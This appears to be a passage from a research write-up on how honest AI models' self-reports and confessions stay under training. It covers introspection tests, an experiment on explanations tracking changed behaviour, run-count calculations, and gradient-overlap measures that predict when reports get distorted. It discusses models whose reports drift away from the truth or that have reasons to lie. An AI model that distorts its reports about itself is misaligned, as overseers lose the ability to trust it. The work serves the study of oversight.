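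Tests of self-knowledge have had mixed results, so it's unclear how large an advantage to expect when models report on themselves. In one of the more favourable tests, *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), models that weren't fine-tuned for the task generally estimated their own outputs better than other models did (p = 0.021). *Can LLMs Introspect?* suggests a useful baseline, a linear probe that reads only the input embeddings (the numbers a model first assigns to the words of a prompt). In the tests the paper examined, such a probe did as well as the model itself. If the probe matches the reporter, the reporter's accuracy isn't evidence of inside knowledge.

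### The closest experiment so far

No published study appears to have run all four arms, but Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) carried out much of the old-and-new comparison in *Introspective Coupling*. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a suggested answer and trained it to state how its answer would change without the suggestion. The training labels described the original model's behaviour and never changed. A penalty discouraged the model's answers from drifting, but they still drifted somewhat.

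The labels described the model's original behaviour, but the trained model's explanations matched that behaviour only 78.5% of the time and its current behaviour 88% of the time. When the two behaviours differed, the explanations matched the current one in 79% of cases (82% on moral judgements and 63% on refusals). A fresh copy of the original model trained on labels for the new behaviour also scored only 78.5%, so the new behaviour wasn't simply easier to explain.

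Guo and colleagues then added data that changed the model's behaviour but contained no explanations, and the model's explanations tracked the change, as developers want. In one test, the model learned answers to nonsense questions. It correctly explained its behaviour on 90.5% of these questions and on 79.8% of new nonsense questions, while an explainer that had never seen any nonsense did no better than chance. In four other tests, the data included ordinary chats, warm replies, web text and blunt refusals. Each time, the new explainer described its current behaviour better than its original behaviour, and better than an explainer without the extra data did.

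Without the penalty on drift, however, the explanations matched the original behaviour better than the current one. Guo and colleagues varied the share of labels that agreed with the model's current behaviour. Explanations tracked that behaviour when at least 70% of the labels agreed with it, but not when 60% or fewer did. If the labels stayed fixed, a large shift in values could therefore stop explanations from tracking the model, so the crossed experiment should include shifts of several sizes. But agreement can't be the only factor. Higher learning rates caused more drift, yet explanations matched the current behaviour better than the original by a wider margin. With small LoRA adapters, behaviour drifted less, but explanations matched the current behaviour no better than the original.

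The study also leaves out the conditions that matter most for a confession, since the explanations came from supervised examples rather than an honesty reward and the task gave the model no reason to lie. No arm had a separate reporter that kept training as the actor changed. The main experiments ran explanation training alongside the data that changed the behaviour, so they don't show how long the explanations keep tracking the behaviour after explanation training stops. The significance tests compare answers to individual questions, so they don't account for variation between training runs.

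### How many runs the test needs

Disclosure can vary widely between runs of the same method. In the Countdown experiments by Feng and colleagues, its standard deviation between runs was 0.189 without an anchor and 0.089 with one. Without an anchor, the gap between two runs of the same method therefore has a standard deviation of 0.189 × √2, or 0.267. If the results roughly follow a bell curve, about 71% of such pairs would differ by at least 10 percentage points. If one method were 10 points better than another on average, and each were run once, the worse method would still score higher about 35% of the time.

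For two independent arms, the number of runs needed in each is approximately

n = 2 · (z₁ + z₂)² · σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the true difference the developer wants to detect. The value z₁ sets the risk of a false alarm and is 1.96 for a two-sided 5% level. The value z₂ sets the power, the chance of detecting a real difference, and is 0.84 for 80%. For a difference of 0.10:

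- with σ = 0.189, n = 2 × 7.85 × 0.0357 / 0.01, or about 56 runs per arm
- with σ = 0.089, n = 2 × 7.85 × 0.0079 / 0.01, or about 13 runs per arm

The crossed experiment needs more runs because it mainly tests whether the report reward makes a bigger difference with shared weights than with separate ones. This compares two differences, which doubles the variance. Detecting an interaction of 0.10 would take roughly 450 runs in total (about 112 per arm) with the larger standard deviation, or about 100 with the smaller one. Bottman and Oblomkov's logic runs took about 10 hours per 100 steps on one graphics processor, so 450 100-step runs would take about 4,500 hours. That is feasible for a model with 3 billion weights but not for a frontier model.

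More test questions per run wouldn't solve the problem, because they only measure each run more precisely. Continuing many times from one saved state takes less compute. The median standard deviation in Feng and colleagues' tests of this kind was 0.10. With that much variation, an experiment would need about 16 continuations per arm, but the result would apply only to that saved state. All these numbers hold only if a new experiment is as variable as Countdown. Near a threshold like the one in the logic task, some runs stay honest and others collapse, so the standard deviation could be much larger.

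### Measuring gradient overlap during training

Gradient overlap can reveal pressure on the reports before their accuracy changes. Bottman and Oblomkov measured a version of it for their code models. Using the gradient of the log-odds of the verdict "buggy", they compared how far an update on correct programs would move the verdict on buggy programs with how far an update on buggy programs would move it. To keep noise from counting as overlap, they split the buggy programs into two random halves and never multiplied a gradient by itself. They also repeated the calculation with the weighting that the Adam optimiser applies. The ratio of the first effect to the second was 0.89 for one model and 0.99 for the other, so updates on correct programs carried over almost completely to buggy ones.

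From these values, they calculated that honesty would fall at first if pr/b was below about 2.1, and that above about 2.2 the models would start calling correct programs buggy. At a ratio of 1.25, one model's detection of buggy programs fell from 66% to 0% before recovering to 39%. At 2, both models judged correct programs about as well after training as before. At 3, the share of correct programs they called correct fell from 80% to 45% in one model and from 74% to 52% in the other. These are single runs, and large overlap is unsurprising when both kinds of program require the same verdict. Still, a measurement from before training predicted where spillover would appear.

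For a confession, the developer would measure the overlap between the task update and the gradient of the log-odds of an honest report on a fixed transcript. Because the transcript doesn't change, the correct report doesn't either, so an update that lowers those log-odds pushes the report towards distortion. For a question about the model's general behaviour, the correct answer may change with the update, so overlap alone can't show whether the report is being distorted or is tracking a real change in behaviour. Log-odds are a better measure than log-probabilities because the gradient of a log-probability shrinks as the probability approaches 1. At a probability of 0.99, it is only 1% as large as the gradient of the log-odds, which could make strong pressure look weak.

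This measurement can distinguish cancelled pressure from absent pressure while the report reward stays on. In the two-weight example, honesty on the rewarded question settles at a constant level, but its overlap with the task gradient is still −0.6.

Low overlap on the sampled questions doesn't establish low overlap on others. Suppose the task gradient were (−0.8, 0.6). Its inner product with the rewarded question's gradient, (0.6, 0.8), is −0.48 + 0.48 = 0, so that question looks safe. With the unrewarded question's gradient, (0.6, −0.075), the inner product is −0.48 − 0.045 = −0.525, and honesty on that question falls almost as fast as before. In a model with billions of weights, a task update can be orthogonal to the gradients of thousands of sampled reports and still change many reports that the developer didn't sample.

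If a developer draws 300 questions at random from a pool and none has a large overlap, the developer can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the pool has one at that point in training. Later updates can change the overlap, and the result doesn't cover questions outside the pool, such as one about a motive the developer hadn't considered.
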